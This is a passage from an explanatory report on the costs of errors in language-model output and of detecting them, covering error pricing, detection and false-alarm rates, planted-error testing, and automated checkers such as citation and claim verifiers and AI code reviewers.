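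Whether the average is misleading depends on who bears the loss. A large company that sends millions of replies can absorb an occasional $10,000 loss and may reasonably treat the two systems as equal, but a small firm might not survive one. Even a large company should worry if many errors can happen at once, for example if an update makes the model give the same dangerous advice to thousands of customers.

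Developers can also train models to avoid the worst outcomes. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that good outputs can offset toxic ones when training limits only the average, so its method focuses on the worst cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose caution the operator can adjust without retraining. Applying either method to factual errors would require a score for the harm each error does.

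Rare events remain hard to estimate with any of these measures. A random sample of 300 of system B's replies would miss its one disaster 97% of the time, and the estimated average and CVaR would both be zero. *Conformal Tail Risk Control* offers statistical guarantees that hold for samples of limited size, but it still requires people to score the harm in a sample of outputs.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) prices errors that have a defensible cost, such as a mistaken refund. For grave errors that don't, such as a severe clinical error, it sets a maximum probability instead of including them in the average. An organisation first rules out every system that exceeds a limit, then chooses the one with the highest net value from the rest. Savings on routine work therefore can't compensate for an excessive risk of a patient's death.

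A limit still involves a trade-off between money and harm. Suppose an extra check would reduce grave errors from two in 10,000 outputs to one and add $1 to the cost of each output. An organisation that pays for the check spends $10,000 for every grave error it avoids. One that sets a looser limit to save the money has decided that avoiding the error isn't worth that much. Zellinger and Thomson's framework relies on the same principle, a standard result in optimisation that every limit has an implied price under suitable conditions.

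Strict limits are also hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, a perfect grader would have to check about 30,000 random outputs and find no grave errors to confirm a limit of one in 10,000. An organisation may therefore have to rely partly on safeguards, such as preventing the model from taking irreversible actions on its own.

### Whose loss counts

If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for returning a $900 laptop, the company might lose $20 in goodwill while the customer loses $900. A company that counts only its own loss will spend too little on accuracy. Abbas and colleagues argue that the price of an error should cover everyone it affects, and that payments between the parties should count only for the net damage they cause. If the chatbot wrongly grants a $50 refund, the company loses $50 but the customer gains it, so the net damage is mainly the time spent sorting out the mistake.

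This approach suits a regulator or a public hospital better than a company deciding how much to spend, since the company doesn't normally pay for its customers' losses. Abbas and colleagues recognise that companies benefit from low prices and loose limits. They want outsiders to help set both, and they want companies to publish them with reasons.

Errors may also affect some groups of users more than others. Suppose a system makes a grave error in 0.5% of its answers in English, which 90% of its users speak, and in 5.5% of its answers in another language, which the rest speak. The overall rate is 1%, so the system meets a 1% limit even though a tenth of its users face more than five times that rate. Abbas and colleagues therefore apply the limits on grave errors to each affected group separately.

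### When the use is unknown

The developer of a general-purpose model rarely knows what a user will do with its text, whereas a bank knows the size of a card payment before deciding whether to approve it. Cook notes in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* that generated code may be low-risk when an experienced programmer asks for it, but that a non-programmer shouldn't use a model to write code for a safety-critical system.

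The stakes can also change after the model has written the text. Furze's *Cost versus Catchability in AI Use* gives the example of an internal discussion paper that someone forwards to the board, and argues that the cost of an error only rises as a document moves on. That claim is too strong, because people throw many drafts away, but the possibility of a higher cost is a good reason to check a document again before using it for something more important.

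An organisation that doesn't know the price can calculate the result for several, in what Zellinger and Thomson call a sensitivity table. For the two models in the earlier example, with the other prices unchanged, it looks like this:

| Price of error | First model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.22 | $1.92 |
| $5 | $1.97 | $2.22 |
| $10 | $3.22 | $2.72 |
| $50 | $13.22 | $6.72 |

The cautious model is cheaper whenever an error costs more than about $6.70. A company that thinks an error costs it between $10 and $50 can choose the cautious model without narrowing the range.

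If the price of an error varies between uses, the average price is enough to choose a single model, provided that errors are equally common in each use. Suppose an error costs $2 in 90% of cases and $200 in the other 10%, an average of $21.80. The cautious model is then the better choice, at $3.90 per question. If the company can identify the use before it picks a model, it can send the low-stakes questions to the first model and pay $3.27 per question. Asking users what they need the answer for would be worth up to $0.63 per question.

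### Errors caught in review

The price of an error also depends on when someone notices it. If a reviewer catches it before anyone relies on the output, the organisation pays for a correction, or at most the redo cost (H), the cost of having a person do the task from the start. If nobody catches it, the cost is the loss from an undetected error (L). Five minutes of rework is an example of H, and the malpractice estimate covers only part of L.

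L is usually much larger because other people act on the error, and some of what they do is hard to reverse. A lawyer who looks up an invented citation before filing a document loses a few minutes. If the lawyer files the document without checking, the opposing lawyers and the judge spend time on the citation too, and the lawyer may lose the client's trust. Furze cites a catalogue of 1,809 legal cases involving hallucinations, in which opposing counsel or a judge usually discovered the fabricated citations.

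Suppose an error that gets past reviewers costs $1,000, one they catch costs $10 to correct, and they catch 80% of errors. The average cost per error is 0.80 × $10 + 0.20 × $1,000 = $208, of which $200 comes from the errors they miss. Using $1,000 for every error would overstate the average cost almost fivefold, and using $10 would understate it by a factor of about 20.

These figures exclude the cost of review, which the organisation pays for correct outputs as well as wrong ones. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) includes that cost in a model of security operations centres, where staff monitor computer systems for attacks. It finds that using language models is unprofitable in most of the configurations it examines, after counting the time operators spend validating outputs and redoing failed tasks.

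## What human checking takes and what it catches

The saving from a review depends on three quantities. Verification cost, V, is the time or money spent checking one output, whether or not the check finds an error. The other two, as for a judge, are the detection rate, d, for wrong outputs and the false alarm rate, f, for acceptable ones. Many studies report only the time, or a proxy such as the number of edits. This can mislead, because in each of two recent experiments, one tool that sped up checking also made people miss more errors.

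### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a model drafts a reply to a customer who wants to return a laptop, and an employee checks it before sending it:

| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The draft waits in a queue | 35 |
| The employee reads the question and the draft | 1 |
| The employee finds the returns policy | 2 |
| The employee compares the draft with the policy and rejects it | 1 |
| The employee changes "60 days" to "30 days" | 0.5 |
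| A colleague checks the new version | 1.5 |

Checking this draft took 1, 4, 6 or 41 minutes, depending on what the company counts. The most useful figure for V is 4 minutes, measured from when the reviewer opens the output to when they accept or reject it. V includes the time spent searching for the policy because the employee can't judge the draft without it. V excludes correction time because the company pays for corrections only after a rejection, whereas it pays V for every output checked. The colleague's 1.5 minutes are a second check with its own V. The time in the queue uses nobody's labour, so it belongs with the price of latency.

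A company can convert checking time into money by multiplying it by the reviewer's hourly pay. At $30 an hour, four minutes cost $2, the price of a review in the inbox example. The same four minutes of a lawyer's time at $150 an hour would cost $10. The full cost also includes taxes and benefits and, if reviewers are in short supply, the value of the other work they could have done. If a company leaves the checking to its customers, V is zero in its own accounts even though the customers still spend time checking.

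V also depends on how many outputs share the same evidence. If the employee looks up the policy once and then checks ten drafts against it, the average time per draft falls from 4 minutes to 2.2. So if an experiment measures V by having people check many answers against one document, the result will be too low for someone who opens a new document for every answer.

### Planting errors to measure detection

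A company needs to know both the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f before it can interpret V, the minutes spent on review. An employee who approves every draft unread has a V near zero and raises no false alarms, but misses every error. Rejecting every draft would catch all the errors, but it would also reject every correct draft.

Ordinary review records don't contain these rates, because nobody writes down the errors that a reviewer overlooked. The company can estimate the rates by planting errors. It takes 200 drafts that it has already confirmed are correct, puts an error into 40 of them at random, and gives all 200 to a reviewer who doesn't know which are which. If the reviewer rejects 30 of the 40 altered drafts and 16 of the 160 others, d is 75% and f is 10%. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for d is wide, from 60% to 86%. The company must also make sure that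 the altered drafts never reach a customer.

Once the company knows d, it can estimate how many errors the reviewer misses in normal work. If the reviewer finds 12 wrong drafts in the next batch, the batch probably contained about 16, so about four went out. Software engineers call this method error seeding. It works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A reply that gives the wrong country is easier to catch than one that gives the wrong deadline. Reviewers may also be more alert in a test where a fifth of the drafts are wrong than in a job where one in 50 is wrong.

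A reviewer who spots one error may overlook a second in the same draft. If the company discards rejected drafts, the second error doesn't matter. But if the reviewer corrects only the first and sends the draft, the customer still receives a wrong answer. A company that repairs outputs should therefore measure the share of individual errors that reviewers find, or check the repaired version again.

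### Edits, searches and workload

Translation researchers faced this problem early, because agencies have long paid people to correct machine translations, a job known as post-editing. In 2006 Matthew Snover and colleagues introduced the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER. An editor makes the fewest changes that give the translation the right meaning in fluent language. In its common form,

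HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected text.

Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase. The sentence "Return the laptop within 60 days and enclose the receipt" has ten words, so correcting "60" to "30" gives an HTER of 10%. An editor who missed the wrong number but replaced three other words for style would produce an HTER of 30%. If the sentence had been right and the editor had left it unchanged, the HTER would have been zero, whether the editor spent ten minutes checking it against the policy or didn't check it at all.

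In 2001, Hans Krings, who studied translators at work, divided post-editing effort into time, technical effort (keystrokes and other operations) and mental effort. The division explains why a small edit can follow a long check. Changing "60" to "30" takes two keystrokes, but to know that it needs changing, the checker has to search for the correct figure and compare the two. Mental effort is the hardest part to measure. Researchers infer it from pauses, eye movements or ratings, but a long pause may come from hard thinking or from an interruption.

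Newer studies still count edits. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to revise two model-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars missions. Participants revised one draft with ordinary source citations and the other with PaperTrail, an interface that splits a model's answers into claims, matches them to evidence in the papers, and shows which claims lack support and what the answers left out. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail, rating it 3.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2 with ordinary citations. "Reliance" hardly differed, at 0.75 and 0.73, where 1 means the participant changed nothing.

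Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust didn't change behaviour, and suggest that one reason was lack of time, which more than half of the participants complained about. But their reliance score measures editing rather than checking. It is 1 minus the number of word changes divided by the length of the longer version, ignoring common words such as "the". In a draft with 150 counted words, correcting one wrong figure gives a reliance of 0.99, while polishing 40 words gives 0.73. One participant edited nothing but had questioned the model to verify its answers. The study doesn't report how many errors anyone found, so it can't show whether PaperTrail improved detection.

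Counting the searches people make is one way to approximate the work of checking. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested BLIP, a tool that finds a short passage from which the model gives the same answer as it does from the whole document. Eight people judged answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. Without a passage, they typically made about two keyword searches and skimmed more than 18 matches. They rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search. The study did not measure how long checking took or whether people caught errors.

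Lin and colleagues also report a "human review effort" of 3% to 12% for BLIP, but this measures the share of the document a reviewer would have to read, not the time this would take. It also assumes that reading the passage is enough. BLIP guarantees that the passage leads the model to the same answer, but that answer may still be wrong. If the model misread a police report, a careful reader might notice the mistake from the passage. But if the question was which officers used force, someone who reads only a passage naming one officer won't know that another page names a second.

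The police records come from a project covering more than 3,500 cases, in which journalists often review by hand documents that are dozens of pages long. An engineer on the project wrote a keyword search that made review seven times as fast, but it missed relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones. Click counts are just as ambiguous. PaperTrail users clicked 12 times on average, compared with eight for the ordinary interface, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers note that extra clicks could mean deeper checking or confusion about the interface.

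Researchers can also ask people how hard the work felt, usually with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Average ratings for PaperTrail and the ordinary interface were almost identical. These ratings help predict whether staff will tolerate a tool, but a low rating can mean either that the output was easy to check or that the reviewer hardly checked it.

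### Faster checks that catch fewer errors

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, allows a comparison of how long checking takes with how well it detects errors. They recruited 162 members of the public to check details, such as a study's location or main finding, that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers planted errors in about 30% of the details by asking the model for plausible but incorrect versions. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

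The paper reports accuracy, A, and the share of answers that people accepted, C. Accurate verdicts are the correct answers that people accept and the wrong ones they catch, so

A = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × d.

People accept those same correct answers plus the wrong ones they miss, so

C = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.3 × (1 − d).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A − C = 0.3 × (2d − 1). For the group with the whole article, A was 85.7% and C was 71.5%, which makes d about 74% and f about 9%. The same calculation for each group gives:

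| What the reviewer saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The explanations cut checking time by almost half, with no statistically significant differences in accuracy, but people who read them missed about 60% of the errors. At these speeds, a reviewer with the whole article catches about 17 errors an hour and misses six. A reviewer with explanations checks 80% more answers in that time, but still catches about 17 errors and misses 25.

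Accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 5% of answers were wrong and both rates stayed the same, explanations, which caught the fewest errors, would have the highest accuracy at 95%, compared with 90% for the whole article and 84% for the paragraphs.

The explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept what they read, since false alarms fell along with detection. Participants showed no sign of noticing a problem, and their confidence in their verdicts was about the same in all three groups. They rated their workload lower with explanations than with the whole article, and they also put more trust in the model that had extracted the answers. The design may have exaggerated the effect, because participants were told that a different AI would check each answer, when that AI was actually prompted to justify it. Irons and colleagues suggest testing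 explanations that give evidence without recommending a verdict, or that argue both for and against the answer.

The paragraphs seem to offer the best compromise, but people who saw them caught more errors partly because they were more suspicious. The gap between the detection and false alarm rates was about 65 points with either the paragraphs or the whole article, so the paragraphs didn't clearly make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For short facts, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, which are closer to most free-form output, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also slightly more accurate than those with the paragraphs, though that difference could be chance.

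The times and rates come from favourable conditions. The researchers timed only the verdicts that turned out to be right, and they used one article for five answers. They also replaced people who repeatedly failed to open the supporting material or rushed through the articles, and such people would lower the detection rate in a real office. However, professionals with a stake in the result might check more carefully than paid volunteers.

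Highlighting can have a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues had models mark the key facts in a question and highlight the same facts in their reasoning, so readers could match them by colour. 63 students then each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without the highlights. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong, and the errors were the models' own. Using the models' own errors avoids doubt about whether planted errors are realistic, but it is possible only when someone already knows the right answers.

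| | Average time | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84% | 55% |
| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 79% | 72% |

Highlights cut the time by a quarter and reduced false alarms from 21% to 16%, but detection fell by 17 points. Results varied a lot between students, and a limit of two minutes per answer ruled out long checks.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than they are wrong. By their figures, this holds when fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. But accuracy gives a missed error the same weight as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as harmful, as in the inbox example, highlights reduce the total harm from reviewers' mistakes only when fewer than about 3% of answers are wrong. Counting the time highlights save would raise that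 threshold somewhat.

### Whether people check at all

Everyone in these experiments had to give a verdict, but elsewhere people can use an answer without checking it. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked an open question about whether people checked the results of generative AI, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% checked rarely or never.

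People checked because they had seen mistakes before, because the task was important, or because an error would embarrass them in front of a client or colleague. A quarter of them mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, most often through a search engine. Those who didn't check said that their tasks were trivial, that they trusted the model, or that checking defeated the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew, so a detection rate measured in the first weeks of a project may not hold later.

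These are self-reports, and some people may have described what they thought they should do. "Sometimes" could also mean one answer in two or one in 50. How often people check matters because they can't catch errors in outputs they skip. If a reviewer catches 74% of the errors in the outputs they check, but checks only half of the outputs at random, the overall detection rate is 37%.

Few people choose at random which answers to check, however. About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This takes little effort and catches absurd answers, but Kelley and colleagues warn that it may leave subtle errors unchecked. A company that tests such a reviewer by planting only obvious errors would overestimate how well the reviewer performs.

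### Time on the whole task

Some surveys ask employees how many hours they lose to reworking AI output. The answers depend on memory and on what each person counts as rework, and a trial by METR is a reason to be cautious about them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had shortened their work by 20%.

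The 19% is the change in total working time, including prompting, waiting and programming, though writers sometimes cite it as the time needed to check AI's code. The total also leaves out part of the checking. Another developer typically reviewed each change before the project accepted it, and the trial counted the time the author spent responding to the review but not the reviewer's time. The developers reported their own hours for each task, so these figures also rely on self-reports, though more specific ones than an overall impression. Becker and colleagues also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, and this kind of record can separate checking from the rest of the work.

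METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why its results are unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for that reason. METR therefore thinks the true time saving is probably larger.

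The trial also had trouble measuring time, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Checking time can be hard to measure for the same reason if a reviewer switches between outputs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead gave each participant eight hours of active human time to speed up the same program. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Counting active time avoids the problem of overlapping tasks, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that time went into checking.

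Company records cover far more work than a trial can. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Coding productivity rose, but the extra review kept some of the gain from reaching the firms' output. This is good evidence that checking can become a bottleneck, but weaker evidence about V, because event logs can show how long a review stayed open but not how long anyone spent reading. More comments could mean worse code or more careful reviewers, and the records don't contain the errors everyone missed.

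### Including the wait for feedback

All the measures so far count work that someone does. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu use a wider definition, which also depends on how long it takes for an error to show:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience.

The feedback delay is the time until events reveal whether the work was right. It is a fraction of a second for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience reduces the cost of verification because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but it also raises the wage. The cost is the hourly wage times the delay, divided by the verifier's level of experience. If the delay is ten hours, a novice with an experience level of 1 and a wage of $30 an hour costs $300, while an expert with a level of 5 and a wage of $100 an hour costs $200. If a shortage of experts doubles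 the expert's wage, that cost rises to $400, and the expert becomes more expensive than the novice despite being quicker.

Catalini and colleagues count the wait for the outcome as part of verification cost because the person who approves the work remains responsible while an error is undetected. Firms don't literally pay a reviewer for that time. In the laptop example, the check takes four minutes, but a wrong deadline might come to light only weeks later, when the shop refuses the return. Under this definition, the reply therefore has a high verification cost.

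The definition reflects a real difference between tasks. A firm can find a programming error within seconds and limit the damage, while a bad investment can lose money for years. But the definition is awkward to use in a budget. If L, the loss from an undetected error, already includes the harm that builds up before anyone notices, adding the delay to V counts that harm twice. The formula also has no separate term for detection or false alarms, so two experts with the same wage and experience have the same verification cost even if one catches twice as many errors.

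When deciding whether a check is worthwhile, it is clearer to count only the reviewer's working time in V and put the consequences of delay into L. A long delay may also be a sign that d is low. If nobody can tell a good investment from a bad one until years later, more hours of review won't catch many mistakes.

Catalini and colleagues also define human checking differently. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, they count it as part of doing the task. Their cost to verify covers only the remaining judgement, which they expect to become scarcer. People learn to recognise errors by doing routine work, so if AI takes over the work of junior staff, fewer of them will become experts who can check the AI's work. This is a prediction from an economic model, not a measured trend. A firm could test it by planting the same kinds of error for each new group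 of reviewers and comparing their detection rates.

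## What automated checking costs and what it misses

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that the volume of AI-written code soon exceeds what people can check thoroughly, and they recommend automated review as one of several safeguards. An automated checker is a program, often a language model, that reads an output and either accepts or flags it. Because it has only two possible answers, the checker is a classifier, even when the output it reads is free text. Like the program that sorts the support inbox, it has a detection rate, a false alarm rate and a price per item.

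When an automated checker decides what happens to each output, correcting the measured error rate for the checker's mistakes doesn't help, because every error it misses still reaches the user and every false alarm still takes somebody's time.

### Tokens, searches, delay and people

The price of an automated check has four parts. The company pays for the tokens that the checker reads and writes, for any web searches it makes, and for the delay while the user waits. It also pays people to deal with the flags:

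cost per output = tokens + searches + price of the delay + share flagged × cost of handling a flag

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, estimated the first two parts for a checker that searches the web. The texts were deliberate misinformation, not ordinary model mistakes. The researchers prompted seven models to write false or misleading articles on subjects such as health, politics and finance, either from a bare topic or by distorting a real news article. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the articles. These are the average costs per article in US cents for four of the models, and for all seven together:

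| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking: tokens | Checking: searches | Checking: total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 6.03 | 9.44 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 6.39 | 11.50 | 17.89 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 6.87 | 13.79 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 7.24 | 14.36 | 21.60 | 169 |
| All seven | 1.45 | 6.40 | 11.46 | 17.86 | 12 |

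Searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. The researchers assumed a price of 2.5 cents per search, which implies an average of between four and five searches per article. They estimated the token cost from the length of the checker's transcripts. A checker that compares an answer with documents the company already has would avoid the search fees.

The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranges from under 4 to 169, mainly because writing costs differed by a factor of 33 between models, while checking costs differed by a factor of only 1.4. If writing became ten times cheaper, the ratio would rise tenfold even though the cost of checking stayed the same. A company deciding whether to check should therefore compare the 18 cents that checking costs with the harm an unchecked error might do.

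Paying the 18 cents doesn't guarantee a verdict, because the checker could use only public web pages and couldn't settle claims that required an expert or private records. Some of the distorted articles were mostly true. In those written with one prompting method, the checker found support for 83% of the claims, compared with about 96% in the real articles they came from. A cheaper check that sampled two or three claims from such an article could easily find nothing wrong.

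### When most flags are false alarms

The cost of handling flags depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose 2% of a company's outputs are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. In a batch of 1,000 outputs:

- 20 are wrong, and the checker flags 18 of them.
- 980 are acceptable, and the checker flags 98 of them.

Only 18 of the 116 flags are real, so the checker's precision, or positive predictive value, is about 16%. With base rate b,

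precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Catching every wrong output would raise the checker's precision only to 17%. Cutting its false alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise precision to 65%. The same checker would also be more precise if more outputs were wrong. If 20% were wrong, 69% of its flags would be real errors.

A checker with a precision of 16% is still useful. Without it, a reviewer has to read 50 outputs on average to find one error, and with it, between six and seven. If reviewing an output takes a person four minutes and costs $2, reading the 116 flagged outputs costs $232, compared with $2,000 for reading all 1,000. But $196 of the $232 is spent on false alarms. A checker that costs one cent per output would add $10, so the company would spend almost 20 times as much on false alarms as on the checker.

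### Citation checkers

Scientific conferences face this problem when they screen papers for invented references. The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) used 2,526 reference entries, some genuine and some with one of 14 kinds of fault, to test programs that detect such citations. The programs check whether a work exists and whether the reference gives its title, authors and venue correctly, but not whether the work supports the sentence that cites it.

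Detection rates ranged from 22% to 92%, and false alarm rates from 4% to 70%. The table gives results for five of the language models and for bibtex-updater, a program that looks entries up in databases. It assumes that 2% of citations are faulty:

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 citations | Share of flags that are real | Model cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
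| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | 66 | 25% | about $0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 59 | 16% | $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 169 | 11% | $5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 176 | 10% | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 420 | 4% | $1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 706 | 3% | $0.25 |

The cheapest model to run can be the most expensive to use once the cost of checking its flags is included. If a person takes one minute to check a flag and earns $30 an hour, checking DeepSeek's flags costs $353 per 1,000 citations. Checking Opus 4.7's flags costs $85 and finds almost exactly as many faulty citations.

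Kim and colleagues conclude that the false alarm rate largely decides whether a checker is worth deploying. For a conference with few faulty citations and limited reviewer time, they recommend a checker that rarely raises false alarms. They prefer a higher detection rate if faults are common, as in a queue of papers already under suspicion, or if a missed fabrication costs far more than an extra flag. Based on the table, if each flag takes one minute to check, using Opus instead of Gemini costs an extra $57 per 1,000 citations and catches between eight and nine more faulty ones. Opus is therefore the better choice if missing a faulty citation costs more than about $7, even though a smaller share of its flags are correct.

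Access to databases can make a checker worse by increasing its false alarms. When GPT-5.1 could look up each entry, its detection rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate rose to 48%. Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate more than doubled with a similar setup. The models tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. To isolate the effect, the researchers applied fixed rules to three databases. Flagging an entry if it was missing from any database gave a false alarm rate of 73%, while flagging it only if it was missing from all three gave 5%. The second rule caught only 25% of the faults, because a real title with the wrong authors still produces a match. Bibtex-updater avoids this by also comparing the other details with the record it finds. It did well in the test, but the researchers developed it alongside the benchmark,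 so they treat its results as an upper bound.

A checker's error rates can also change after measurement. Opus 4.7's false alarm rate on the same entries rose from 7% to 15% between May and September 2026, under the same model name. Rewording the prompt changed false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers published in 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data. These models are no longer the newest, so a conference should test current ones on a sample of its own references and repeat the test periodically.

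The assumed base rate is also uncertain, because GPTZero counted papers rather than citations, and one bad reference among 40 is enough to put a paper on its list. If only 0.5% of citations were faulty, about 3% of Opus's flags would be correct. The ranking of the checkers also depends on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details counts as a hallucination.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

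A company that already has the evidence can use a much cheaper checker. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared two models on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. Jev is a commercial model that writes no text and returns only a verdict with a probability. GPT-6 Astra is a leading language model, which was told to answer with only the verdict. Jev cost about 5 cents per 1,000 claims and Astra cost $8.93, 187 times as much.

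The main measure averages accuracy on supported claims with accuracy on unsupported claims within each of 11 datasets, then averages those scores across the datasets. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. But Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The published counts also make it possible to work out the false alarm rates:

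| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 77% | 18% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 27% | $8.93 |

Astra catches more unsupported claims partly because it rejects more claims of every kind. If 2% of claims are unsupported, it would raise about 84 more flags per 1,000 claims than Jev and catch about two more errors. If human review costs $2 per flag, the extra flags would cost $169, while the difference in model prices would add less than $9. The 187-fold difference in model prices would then account for only about 5% of the difference in total cost.

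Do Rosario and Atef also simulated a cascade that keeps Jev's high-confidence verdicts and sends the remaining claims to Astra. About 30% of claims went to Astra, which brought the cost to $2.92 per 1,000. Accuracy was 74.1%, too close to that of either model alone to show a difference, and the cascade approved 19.2% of unsupported claims. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random gave about the same accuracy for $2.81. Jev's probability separated supported claims from unsupported ones well, but it was less good at separating Jev's right verdicts from its wrong ones, which is what a cascade depends on. The cascade cost less than Astra alone because it used Astra less often, and the test was too small to show that Jev's confidence helped choose the right claims to send.

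The researchers work for a company that sells claim verification, so they have an interest in cheap checkers, though they released their data and report several results unfavorable to the cascade. Telling Astra not to explain its answers may also have hurt Astra's performance. Raising its reasoning setting with that instruction still in place increased the cost to $10.70 and reduced false approvals by only one point.

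### Asking a second model

A company can also run two checks on each output. Since models tend to make the same mistakes, a reviewer from another developer might add more than a second review by the model that wrote the output. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs. Each had five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

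The mixed pair may have found more errors because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, rather than because variety helps. On the 29 pieces where both GPT-5.4 reviews worked, those two reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a gap that could be chance. The results also varied between runs, from 45% to 57% for mixed pairs and from 30% to 43% for pairs of Claude reviews, so the headline comparison uses one of the better mixed pairs. A weaker second model is unlikely to help much. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% to 24% of the errors per review, compared with 27% for Claude.

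The best pair of reviewers missed 65 of the 150 planted errors. Between 21% and 35% of the reviewers' findings matched a planted error. Their real precision was probably higher, because Song counted correct reports of other defects as false alarms. The matching program could also credit a finding that named the right line but didn't identify the fault. Song recorded token counts only for the Gemini reviewers, so the study can't show what each extra error cost to find.

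### Code that passes its tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used real mistakes by coding agents instead of planted errors. They collected 90 patches, or proposed code changes, for the web framework Django, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. After running stricter tests and rechecking the labels, they classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project's code and run their own tests:

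| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents | 22 seconds |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents | 39 seconds |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents | 49 seconds |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents | 30 seconds |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents | 59 seconds |

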